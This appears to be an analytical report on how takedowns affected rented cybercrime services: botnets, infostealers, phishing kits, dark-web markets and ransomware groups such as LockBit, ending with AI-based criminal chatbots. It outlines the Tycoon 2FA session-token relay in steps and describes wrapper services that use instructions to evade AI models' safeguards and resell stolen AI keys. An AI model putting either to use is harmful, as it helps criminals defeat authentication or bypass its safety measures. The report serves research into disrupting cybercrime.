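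Operators and customers used some of the four botnets far more than others. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attributes more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to KimWolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Aisuru therefore accounted for over 60% of the commands, and losing Mossad would have barely reduced the total.

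Authorities seized domains and virtual servers that the operators used to control the devices, but the devices stayed infected, as they had after the disconnection of McColo. Security practitioners expected a similar recovery. Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* quotes one who thought the botnets would likely be rebuilt because "the devices and business model remain". The day after the announcement, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) described a new challenger already appearing. FastNetMon sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it has an interest in the threat continuing.

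The number of very large attacks (above one terabit per second) fell by almost 69% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026), a Dutch summary of Cloudflare's figures. Cloudflare sees a possible link to the action against the four botnets.

The timing doesn't fit a simple version of that explanation. Both quarters came after the March action, so an immediate effect should have appeared by the second quarter, and the later fall would need another cause. That cause may be the May 20 arrest of a 23-year-old Ottawa man, whom Canadian police detained on suspicion of building and running KimWolf (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Attacks this large are also rare enough that a few busy customers could change the quarterly count considerably. Weekly figures starting before March would show whether the decline began with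 the seizures, with the arrest or at some other time.

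## What did takedowns do to rented malware and phishing kits?

A booter's customer only fills in a web form, because the operator carries out the attack. Customers who rent malware or a phishing kit do more themselves. They choose the victims, send the emails and decide what to do with the stolen passwords. But most still depend on servers that the operator runs, and these servers have been the main target of police and technology companies.

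### What the subscriber gets and what the operator keeps

Lumma Stealer steals passwords, card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) shows plans priced at $250, $500 and $1,000. Depending on the plan, subscribers could build their own version of the malware, add tools to hide it and view the stolen data through an online panel. Lumma's operators kept control of the command servers, which instruct infected computers and collect the stolen data. Recorded Future's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that affiliates rented their own hosting for fake websites and paid other specialists to hide the malware from antivirus software.

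Operators also supply updates, which matter because security companies learn to recognize old versions. Lumma's operator offered its full source code for $20,000, and a buyer could in principle have run it without the operator's servers and been unaffected by their seizure.

Tycoon 2FA was a phishing kit that cost $350 a month, according to CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026). Subscribers got email attachments, fake login pages and a dashboard for running their campaigns. One security company estimated that it had 89% of the market for rented kits at its height, according to SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks*.

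Its main attraction was that it could defeat multifactor authentication, which asks for something like a one-time code as well as a password. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) explains how:

1. The victim follows a link to a fake Microsoft or Google login page and enters a password.
2. Tycoon's server passes the password to the real website, which asks for a code.
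3. The server relays that request to the victim and sends the victim's answer back.
4. The real website returns a session token, which keeps a user logged in, and the server copies it.
5. The criminal uses the copied token to enter the account without a password or a code.

All this requires a server running when the victim logs in. The operator normally provided it, but some customers ran modified copies of the kit on their own servers, according to Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026).

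### Emotet, Lumma and Operation Endgame

Seizing a command server, like disconnecting McColo, leaves computers infected and open to recapture. Police can make recapture harder by cleaning the computers or arresting the operators.

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police took over its servers and used them to send an update that deleted Emotet from infected computers on April 25. Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the takedown. Its operators had to build a new network, starting with computers that another program, TrickBot, had infected. Emotet had also been inactive for about five months in 2020 without any police action, so the takedown may not explain the whole absence.

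Lumma came back much faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains, and the US Justice Department seized its central command structure. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected computers in the previous two months. The operation cut their connection to Lumma. Microsoft announced no arrests. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had wiped his server, including the backups, but couldn't confiscate it because it was outside their reach. Recorded Future found that Lumma rebuilt its infrastructure within days.

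Security companies disagree about how much Lumma recovered. Trend Micro saw the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dip only slightly in May and return to its usual level during June and July. ESET recorded over 60,000 Lumma detections in the first half of 2025 and fewer than 9,000 in the second half. If Lumma had been back to normal, July and August alone would have produced about 20,000 detections, based on the first half's average of about 10,000 a month. The two companies have different customers, which may explain part of the gap. ESET's detections of fake CAPTCHA pages, one of Lumma's main delivery methods, also fell from over 1.6 million to under 60,000, so Lumma may have lost a channel that ESET was good at catching.

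Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* links a sharp decline in Lumma activity in September to a campaign, allegedly by competitors, that published personal details of Lumma's supposed operators. Customers began moving to the rival programs Vidar and StealC. Trend Micro found that activity rose again from the week of October 20, but ESET judged that Lumma's "glory days are most likely over". By Trend Micro's measure, the campaign therefore did more damage to Lumma than the seizure of its servers.

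Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, has targeted many such services in repeated rounds since May 2024. The first round took down more than 100 servers and led to four arrests. One of its targets, SystemBC, survived and later infected 10,000 devices, according to SecurityWeek. In May 2025, police took down about 300 more servers and issued arrest warrants for 20 people. The November 2025 round hit more than 1,000 servers, and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind the malware VenomRAT.

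The June 2026 round targeted StealC, which had taken on some of Lumma's customers, and Amadey, which installs other malware on infected computers. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* reports that the company disrupted more than 200 command servers and cut off criminals' control of over 18,000 computers, a small number compared with the 140,000 infections it had linked to the two programs in the first two weeks of May. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the authorities also froze money, cleaned infected websites and recovered the credentials. The recovery could protect victims even if both programs return, provided that the victims change their passwords before someone uses them.

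Arrests and the cleaning of infected computers plausibly make a takedown last longer, but we can't tell from these cases by how much. The operations targeted different malware in different years, and some arrests may have missed the people who could rebuild the service.

### RaccoonO365 and Tycoon 2FA

In September 2025, Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a kit for stealing Microsoft passwords. Subscribers could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day. The operators had received at least $100,000, which Microsoft estimates came from 100–200 subscriptions. Authorities later arrested the kit's developer. Microsoft's announcement includes no figures for phishing after the seizure, so the operation's effect is hard to judge.

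Tycoon 2FA is much better documented. On March 4, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners announced the seizure of 330 domains. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* says that by mid-2025, Tycoon accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must refer to a narrower category than all phishing emails, because 30 million is only about 1% of the 2.4–2.7 billion that Microsoft detected each month in spring 2026.

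The 330 seized domains were also only a small part of those Tycoon had used. Trend Micro counted more than 24,000 since 2023, or about 775 a month, so Tycoon went through 330 in about 13 days on average. Losing Cloudflare as a supplier may have hurt Tycoon more. Cloudflare removed the projects on its platform that Tycoon used to hide phishing pages from security researchers, and Tycoon moved most of its domains to other hosts.

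Four companies measured what happened after the Tycoon 2FA takedown. Microsoft's figures come from its *Email threat landscape* (2026), CrowdStrike's from its *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, and Barracuda's from ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*.

| Company | What it counted | Before the seizure | After the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phishing emails | 15.1 million a month in late 2025 | 1.2 million in June |
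| Barracuda | Attacks | About 9 million a month, implied by the fall | Over 2 million a month, down 77% |
| CrowdStrike | Daily Tycoon activity against its customers | Level of early 2026 | 25% of normal for two days, then back to normal |
| Okta | Phishing attempts against its customers | 885 in the month before | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |

Microsoft led the operation and sells email security, so independent counts are a useful check on its figures. CrowdStrike's and Okta's figures show that the seizure did little in the first few weeks. They are consistent with a larger decline later, because CrowdStrike's data cover only March and Okta's end in April. According to Microsoft, volume fell by 15% in March, 22% in April and 74% in May. It is unclear why the largest drop came two months after the seizure.

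The 92% fall that Microsoft reports also depends on its baseline. Its monthly percentages imply about 6 million emails in January and 8.7 million in February, roughly half the late-2025 average. Compared with those two months, volume had fallen 84% by June. That is still a large fall, but over half of the decline from the late-2025 average happened before the seizure. Microsoft suggests that its January action against RedVDS, which many Tycoon customers used to send emails, may have contributed. But volume had already dropped sharply in December, and it rose by 44% in February.

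Okta's detections fell even more steeply before any domains were seized, dropping 92% from a peak of 11,199 in July 2025. In April, Okta recorded 631 detections, 29% fewer than in the month before the seizure, but a decline of that size could have been part of the existing trend.

### Fox Tempest

A code-signing certificate lets a developer digitally sign a program, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Signed programs are less likely to trigger security warnings, so signatures are valuable to criminals who distribute malware.

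Fox Tempest sold a malware-signing service from May 2025, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*. Its operators invented identities and impersonated real organizations to open hundreds of Microsoft accounts, which they used to get certificates through Microsoft's signing service. Customers paid thousands of dollars, uploaded their malware to a website and got it back signed. One customer was Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that attacked schools and hospitals.

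As the supplier, Microsoft could disable the accounts and revoke the certificates. Revoking a certificate marks its signatures as untrusted, so it can affect malware that customers have already distributed, which seizing Fox Tempest's website could not do.

Revocation alone did not stop Fox Tempest, because the operators kept adapting. In February 2026 they moved to virtual machines hosted by outside companies. In May, Microsoft seized their website, took hundreds of the machines offline and blocked access to a site that held their code. Customers complained of trouble using the service, and Fox Tempest tried to move customers to another company's signing service.

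That attempt shows the limit of one supplier's power, since Microsoft can't revoke a certificate that another company issued. Microsoft says it is working with other signing services, much as people trying to cut off card payments had to pursue sellers from one bank to the next. A supplier also has to recognize its criminal customers, and Microsoft's identity checks had let through hundreds of false accounts. The company's evidence of success is mainly the customers' complaints. A count of newly signed malware before and after May would be more informative, especially if it covered certificates from every supplier.

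### Does sustained pressure reshape the market?

When Microsoft announced the Tycoon seizure, it argued that "sustained pressure prevents any single service from remaining dominant" and steadily raises the cost and risk of cybercrime. Microsoft acknowledges that customers switch services after a takedown. Its *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says that Tycoon itself probably became popular because of earlier actions against two other kits, Caffeine and RaccoonO365.

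The timing fits Caffeine better than RaccoonO365. Tycoon already had its 62% share by mid-2025, months before Microsoft seized RaccoonO365's websites. Some RaccoonO365 customers may still have moved to Tycoon that autumn, since CyberScoop reports that Tycoon's volume peaked in November. But Okta's detections were falling by then.

The claim about dominance has held up fairly well since the Tycoon seizure. Microsoft had found no successor of similar scale by the end of June, and Tycoon fell well behind two rivals, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, in Barracuda's data.

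The effect on phishing overall is much less certain. SecurityWeek reports that, by Barracuda's count, attacks using Tycoon and three rival kits rose from about 20 million to over 23 million after the seizure. If attacks using Tycoon fell from about 9 million to 2 million, those using the other three kits roughly doubled, from about 11 million to 21 million, which would more than offset Tycoon's decline.

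In Microsoft's data, by contrast, attacks that hide a phishing page behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated scanners, fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June. Tycoon's share fell from 41% to 12%, which means attacks through other services fell too, from about 7 million to 1.9 million. Evidently, too few customers moved to similar kits to maintain the total. But the drop of over 70% at Tycoon's competitors suggests that something besides the seizure was reducing this kind of phishing.

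Some customers may have changed methods instead. Okta found strong similarities between old Tycoon campaigns and newer ones that trick victims into approving a criminal's device. Services such as EvilTokens sell this method. Other customers may be using copies of Tycoon's code under different names, and their attacks might not be counted as Tycoon attacks.

Switching also appears to be easy. Recorded Future found several Lumma affiliates using other password stealers at the same time, probably in part as insurance against a takedown. On March 17, less than two weeks after the Tycoon seizure was announced, one phishing campaign sent 1.5 million messages that led to pages from at least three kits, including Tycoon.

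Evidence that costs have risen is mostly indirect. Tycoon's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from a trusted intermediary, a precaution that would also turn away some real customers. Rising subscription prices or fewer active customers would be better evidence. Some operators can continue after a disruption. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Outsider kit produced those pages after a disruption led by Google.

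If pressure breaks up the market, the next takedown may achieve less, because no single kit will account for most of the phishing. Investigators would then need to find suppliers that several services share. Amadey and StealC had different developers but relied on the same infrastructure, which allowed Microsoft to target both in one legal case.

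## What happens to a criminal market when its members stop trusting one another?

Every criminal service needs customers who believe a stranger will deliver what they paid for. Some of Lumma's customers left in 2025 after someone exposed its supposed operators, even though its servers still worked. Police had already tried to create this kind of doubt on a drug market in 2017 and in the ransomware group LockBit in 2024.

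### Why criminals need reputations

A criminal who gets nothing for his money can't sue, so criminal markets offer substitutes for the courts, such as escrow and seller reviews from earlier buyers. Sellers also use PGP cryptographic keys to prove on a new market that they earned a good reputation on an old one.

In ransomware, much of this trust comes from the group's brand. Affiliates trust the group to pay them their share, and victims have to decide whether paying will get them a working decryption tool and keep their stolen data private. The promise of privacy is worth a lot of money. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, cites earlier research that found victims willing to pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had stolen their data.

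Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* describes what happens without such safeguards in open chat channels where criminals sold stolen card numbers and phishing kits. Cheats known as rippers took the money and delivered nothing, then changed their names when someone complained. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine card number passes.

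The argument builds on the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose stolen accounts are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to their sellers, spread evenly, and every account is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every account would sell if buyers could see its quality, but they can't. At a price of $80, sellers keep any account worth more than $80 to them, so those on offer are worth an average of $40 to their sellers and $60 to a buyer. If the price drops to $60, sellers also withdraw the accounts worth more than $60, and buyers will pay only $45 for the rest. The same thing happens at any price, so trade stops even though every account is worth more to a buyer than to its seller.

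Rippers make this worse because some of the goods don't exist. Herley and Florêncio call the resulting loss a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50, a working one yields $35, and buyers insist on doubling their money:

> $35 × (1 − share of rippers) = 2 × $3.50

The calculated share of rippers is 80%, but this figure is only illustrative because the yield and the buyers' required profit are both assumptions. None of the market studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

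"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" (2009) argues that cheats impose a tax on every deal in an open criminal market. It predicts that successful criminals will avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they know, leaving the open channels to beginners and cheats. Yet by 2017, according to US officials, more than 40,000 sellers were serving over 200,000 buyers on the drug market AlphaBay. Strangers can evidently trade on a large scale when the market provides reviews and escrow. But buyers and sellers then depend on the market's records and on the honesty of the people who run it, which gives police something to attack.

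### The month when police ran Hansa

A tip about the location of a server led Dutch police to the administrators of Hansa, a drug market smaller than AlphaBay. German police arrested the administrators. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how the Dutch police copied the servers and secretly ran the market for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages, so they could read buyers' street addresses.

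In early July 2017, the FBI took AlphaBay offline without saying so. Many users assumed that the administrators had run off with the money, so they moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running. On July 20, the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed their operation, and the FBI acknowledged that it had taken down AlphaBay. British law enforcement later used a similar trick on a smaller scale by setting up fake booter sites.

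Closing a market had not worked well before. Earlier research found that trade on dark web markets grew after police closed Silk Road and again after they closed its successor.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for a different reaction on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. New registrations there rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers searched for the past identities of all 220 sellers who joined in July and August. They found that 131 had previously sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and that the other 89 had no traceable history. Of the 131:

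- 66% kept both their username and their PGP key.
- 20% changed only the key.
- 8% changed only the username.
- 6% changed both but gave themselves away, for example by registering the new key with an old email address.

Sellers from AlphaBay arrived under recognizable names immediately after it closed. After the Hansa announcement, that flow leveled off and the number of sellers without a history grew. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were experienced sellers who had given up their reputations. That would be a serious loss, since such a seller has to win customers again from nothing.

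Some of the 89 may have been beginners, though. The study doesn't report how many new sellers joined Dream Market in an ordinary month, so it is hard to tell whether 89 was unusual. Only about four of the 220 came from Hansa alone, but Hansa was small, so few would have come from there anyway. Both agencies made their announcements on the same day, so the fear may also have come from learning that the FBI had AlphaBay's servers.

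Sellers don't always seem to change their behavior in response. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* found that sellers moved between markets in much the same pattern before and after a police operation. Markets can also regain some of the lost trust. After several markets closed, someone set up a website called DarkNet Trust to verify sellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web*.

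### How police turned LockBit's website against it

LockBit took 20% of each ransom its affiliates collected. The group accounted for about a quarter of all ransomware attacks in the year before police acted against it, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. Its reputation was already slipping. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* reports that two leading criminal forums had recently banned its leader, who called himself LockBitSupp. Because of the ban, he couldn't use the best places to reassure his affiliates when the police acted.

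The operation went as follows:

1. On February 19, 2024, police took control of LockBit's websites, including the leak site where it published stolen data.
2. The next day they brought the leak site back in its original design. The countdown clocks that had threatened victims now counted down to announcements of arrests and criminal charges. Police also offered victims free decryption keys.
3. Affiliates who logged in to LockBit's control panel saw a personalized message. It told them that the police had taken over and might be in touch.
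4. The NCA disclosed that LockBit's servers still held data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, as its *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports.
5. A few days later, police hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them. Within an hour, people on Telegram were calling him a snitch.
6. On May 7, Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity.

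The seized records also contradicted LockBit's claim that it had expelled the affiliate responsible for an attack on a children's hospital in 2022. LockBit had apologized for the attack, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 more, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

LockBit easily replaced its servers and had a new leak site within five days, but it had more trouble finding people willing to work with it. One criminal who sold access to hacked networks announced he would not deal with anyone from LockBit, and another filed a claim for money he had lost in the disruption. LockBitSupp began requiring a deposit from new affiliates.

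### How much did LockBit shrink?

The NCA counted 194 affiliates before the operation and 69 active ones by May 2024. That drop, which BleepingComputer calls a mass exodus, is a poor measure of how many lost trust, because many of the 194 had never contributed much. By the NCA's count, 75 had never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. Trend Micro reports that LockBitSupp removed affiliates who had brought in no payments, partly to get rid of infiltrators. If he removed all 114 of these, 80 would have been left, only 11 more than the 69 who remained. Some of the 69 may have been newcomers, so more than 11 of the earning affiliates could have left.

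The number of attacks is better evidence. The NCA reports that LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73%. In the first three weeks after the operation, Trend Micro saw only one small group of new attacks, and one of the ransom demands was for just $2,800. LockBit listed 95 victims on its new leak site, but it had attacked more than two-thirds of them before the operation and had apparently copied others from rival groups.

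The NCA led the operation and Trend Micro contributed research to it, so neither is a neutral source. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, warns against confusing publicity with impact. But independent data from Meurs and colleagues support the NCA's and Trend Micro's accounts. LockBit named 672 victims between mid-June 2023 and the operation, or about 38 every two weeks. In the two weeks after the operation, it named 19, probably including some of the old victims that Trend Micro identified.

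Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how police used LockBit's old leak site again in October 2024 to announce more arrests, including that of a suspected developer. By the second quarter of 2025, the security company Halcyon no longer ranked LockBit among the leading groups. But LockBit released a new version of its ransomware that September, so the operation had weakened the brand but not ended it.

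RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that attacking a group's brand is a good way to disrupt ransomware, because members come and go so easily that removing individuals achieves little. Meurs and colleagues provide a rough test of this in their study of 17 interventions against groups that were still active. Police or activists took down the leak site in eight cases, and five of those groups stopped naming victims. In the nine cases without a takedown, only two did.

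There are few cases, and several takedowns came with arrests. Ransomware groups also tend to disappear on their own. The average strain lasted only 70 days in 2022, so some of the seven groups would probably have stopped anyway.

### The groups that criminals damaged themselves

In December 2023, police seized the leak site of ALPHV, a large ransomware group also known as BlackCat, and released a decryption tool. ALPHV named 687 victims in the roughly two years before the seizure and 64 in the eleven weeks after it, so its monthly rate barely changed.

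ALPHV ended by stealing from one of its affiliates. Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, apparently paid a $22 million ransom in early March 2024. The affiliate behind the attack complained on a forum that ALPHV had kept all of it. ALPHV then put up a fake police seizure notice and shut down. Meurs and colleagues describe this as a known kind of exit scam, in which a group pretends that police have caught it to keep its affiliates' money.

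If ALPHV normally took 20% like LockBit, its share would have been $4.4 million, and it stole the other $17.6 million. To earn that much in commission, it would have needed its affiliates to collect another $88 million in ransoms. An operator who expects to stay in business for years may still prefer the commission, but one whose website the FBI has just seized has less reason to wait. The police may therefore have contributed indirectly to the theft.

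After the December seizure, LockBit invited ALPHV's affiliates to join. That month 20 new affiliates signed up, compared with about ten in a normal month, and two months later police had their details too.

Many affiliates of both groups then moved to RansomHub, which went offline without warning at the start of April 2025. Police announced no operation against RansomHub at the time. A rival, DragonForce, announced that RansomHub had joined it, but affiliates could not verify this. Recorded Future (2025) describes the conflict between RansomHub and DragonForce, and possible attacks by DragonForce on three other groups, including LockBit. Google Cloud lists RansomHub among the large groups that disappeared or declined because of police action or quarrels among criminals.

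### Did ransomware earn less?

LockBit declined and ALPHV committed its theft early in 2024, and total ransom payments fell that year. Chainalysis publishes the most widely used estimates of these payments and usually raises them later. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports Chainalysis's first estimate for 2023, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the estimates for 2024 and 2025. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) gives the number of victims named on leak sites.

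| Year | First estimate of payments | Later estimate | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | – |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | About 5,300, implied by the 2025 increase |
| 2025 | $820 million | Expected to reach about $900 million | Nearly 8,000 |

Payments fell in 2024 and then stayed flat in 2025. Comparing each year's first estimate with the previous year's gives a drop of 26% in 2024 and a rise of 1% in 2025, and the later estimates give almost the same result. News reports described an 8% fall in 2025 because they compared a first estimate with a revised one.

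The fall in 2024 also started from an unusually high level. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, offers a separate check because it uses reports from banks and other financial companies. It also puts payments in 2023 at about $1.1 billion, up 77% from 2022. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a record year. The number of incidents in FinCEN's data hardly changed, from 1,512 in 2023 to 1,476 in 2024.

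Ransomware groups, meanwhile, named 50% more victims in 2025. The number grew more slowly in the first half of 2026, when groups claimed 4,641 victims, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to Bitdefender figures in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

These counts are a poor guide to the number of attacks because groups mostly name victims who refuse to pay. If a group attacks 10,000 organizations and half of them pay, it has 5,000 names to publish. If it attacks the same number the next year and only 30% pay, it has 7,000, which is 40% more. Some groups also invent victims or repeat old ones, as LockBit did.

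### Why did fewer victims pay?

Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimate that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023. The share then fell to about 63% in 2024 and 28% in 2025.

The share of victims who paid may have fallen because victims stopped believing the criminals' promises. The LockBit records gave them good reason to doubt those promises, and Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) makes the same case from a more recent leak. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The share fell by nine percentage points in the year of the LockBit disclosures, only slightly more than the seven points of the year before, and the largest drop came the year after.

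Better backups may also explain the fall in total ransom payments. Google Cloud attributes the fall to improved security and faster recovery, along with smaller and less frequent payments. A company that can restore its own files doesn't need a decryption tool, but backups don't keep stolen data private. If backups were the main cause, payments for decryption should have fallen much more than payments to keep data private, but the totals don't separate the two. A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) also found that the average cost of recovering from an attack had risen, so recovery has not become easy.

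Attackers may also have turned to smaller businesses with less money. Poddar reports that the price of access to a hacked network fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. This suggests that a typical victim is now worth less to an attacker, although a glut of hacked networks would also lower the price.

The share of victims who pay may not have fallen so far. A survey by the security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide pay, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). That is almost twice Chainalysis's figure for 2025. Surveys and blockchain estimates cover different victims, and adding many small or false claims to the total would lower the share even if victims were just as willing to pay.

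The sources also differ on the size of ransom payments. The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose by 368% in 2025 to $59,556, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, while the median in the Sophos survey fell from $1 million to $769,000.

Lost trust probably contributed to the drop in 2024, when two of the largest groups failed within weeks of each other. The evidence is much weaker for 2025, when total revenue didn't fall.

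### Where the affiliates went

A year after the LockBit operation, a researcher at the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that affiliates had scattered to new groups or begun to work alone. Halcyon's list for the second quarter of 2025 fits this description, with four new groups and several former leaders in decline. Smaller groups may be less capable, and affiliates who work alone don't have an operator's services.

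But the market soon concentrated again. Google Cloud found that two established groups, Qilin and Akira, filled the gap and helped push the number of named victims to its 2025 record. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Qilin was competing for the lead with a newer group called The Gentlemen. Affiliates have good reason to join a few well-known groups, since victims are more likely to believe a known group's promises and an unknown group may steal the ransom from them.

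Affiliates who distrust one group look for another they can trust, and they take their skills with them. Paul Foster of the NCA told Computer Weekly that the ransomware threat had "plateaued, but not decreased" since the operation against LockBit. He considered this an improvement because the threat had been growing, but he did not give the operation all the credit.

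## What are AI-based criminal services built on?

The services described so far rent out servers, malware or the backing of a known brand. An AI-based criminal service also needs a model, usually one that writes text or code. Criminals don't have the money or skills to build an advanced model, so the operator has to get one from somebody else. Where that model runs largely determines who could cut off the operator's access to it.

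### Four ways to supply a model

The simplest product is a wrapper service, which passes customers' requests to someone else's model. The operator opens an account with an AI company, pays for what customers use and adds a website or chat bot. Most AI companies train and filter their models to refuse harmful requests, so the operator usually also needs instructions that evade these safeguards.

Other sellers offer access in the form of stolen accounts or keys, as the group Storm-2139 did with keys to Microsoft's AI service. Operators can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own server. Some ordinary phishing kits have added AI features.

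| Type of service | Where the model runs | Inputs for the AI | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper service | AI company's servers | Paid account, instructions that evade safeguards | Website or bot, payments, advertising |
| Resold access | AI company's servers | Steady supply of stolen or fake accounts | Sales channel, payments, reputation |
| Model run by the operator | Operator's own or rented servers | Free download, powerful hardware | Website or bot, payments, advertising |
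| Phishing kit with AI features | Varies, since customers may bring their own AI account | Sometimes only a set of instructions | Domains, hosting, bulk messaging, ways to cash out |

These types overlap, since a wrapper service can run on stolen keys. Buyers often can't tell which type they are paying for.

### The first systematic count

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of them advertised a malicious AI service. Those 25 covered 14 services from 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 of the listings. The number of listings for malicious AI services rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023.

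The study's headline figure of 212 services is much larger because it includes 198 public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on an existing model.

Eight of the 14 services charged by the month, from about $65 to $199. Higher prices did not mean better results. BadGPT cost $120 a month, and 22% of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that would compile, compared with 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10 in total. None of the services produced a working attack on the two software flaws that the researchers tested. In a survey, participants recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without AI. These results come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to what a service could do with a current one.

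Lin and colleagues obtained copies of nine services and identified the model behind seven. Six ran on OpenAI models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, ran on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. For three of the seven, the researchers relied partly on a classifier that predicted the model from its answers, but the results matched the sellers' claims or the network traffic. The researchers call some of the models "uncensored", which can mislead because that group includes two OpenAI models that ran only on OpenAI's servers.

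Wrapper services depend heavily on their suppliers. When OpenAI retired two versions of its Davinci model in January 2024 as outdated products, three of the services stopped working, and none was back by March. Connecting a website to a different model is easy, so the sellers may not have been earning enough to bother. They may also have struggled to find a replacement with safeguards as weak as Davinci's.

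The services also used other lawful companies, which could refuse service but rarely did. BadGPT's website used Cloudflare, and several sellers used ready-made online shops that accepted cryptocurrency. XXXGPT kept a demonstration on Poe from July 2023 to at least March 2024, in breach of Poe's rules. After the researchers reported the public chatbots, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT stayed online.

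### What was WormGPT?

WormGPT was the most notorious of the 14. Its seller began advertising it on Hack Forums in July 2023 for €109 a month. The seller's account dated from January 2021, while most competing sellers had opened theirs only in 2023, so WormGPT's seller would have looked more established.

Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and received nothing for three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, which were apparently run by rippers. Other buyers also reported paying for WormGPT and never receiving access.

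The researchers traced $28,325 in payments to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023. This was about $16,000 a month, less than half of what the booter vDOS earned in its best month. The 84 payments came from at most 84 customers. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992, and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27. The researchers say the amounts matched the selling prices, but both averages are so far from the €109 monthly price that many payments were probably for something other than a single month.

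WormGPT's seller then announced that the service was closing because of media pressure, but its storefront was still online in June 2024. Later sellers reused the name for services that ran on other companies' models.

Accounts of the original WormGPT still conflict. Lin and colleagues treat it as a model retrained for crime, though they never obtained a copy. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, calls it a jailbroken model, meaning one induced to ignore its safeguards. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon gave WormGPT as an example of an AI system built from scratch in a June 2026 statement. Kaiser's account is the least plausible because building a model is so expensive.

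The Cambridge study also quotes people who claimed to have developed a much-publicized criminal chatbot, which it doesn't name. They said the chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They complained that the press had exaggerated what it could do.

### From special tools to ordinary models

Since the Malla study, interest has moved away from chatbots made for criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* follows open cybercrime forums until July 2026 and finds that discussion of these chatbots has declined since early 2024. Even at its peak, most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. Many reviewers said the chatbots weren't particularly useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence of users succeeding with them.

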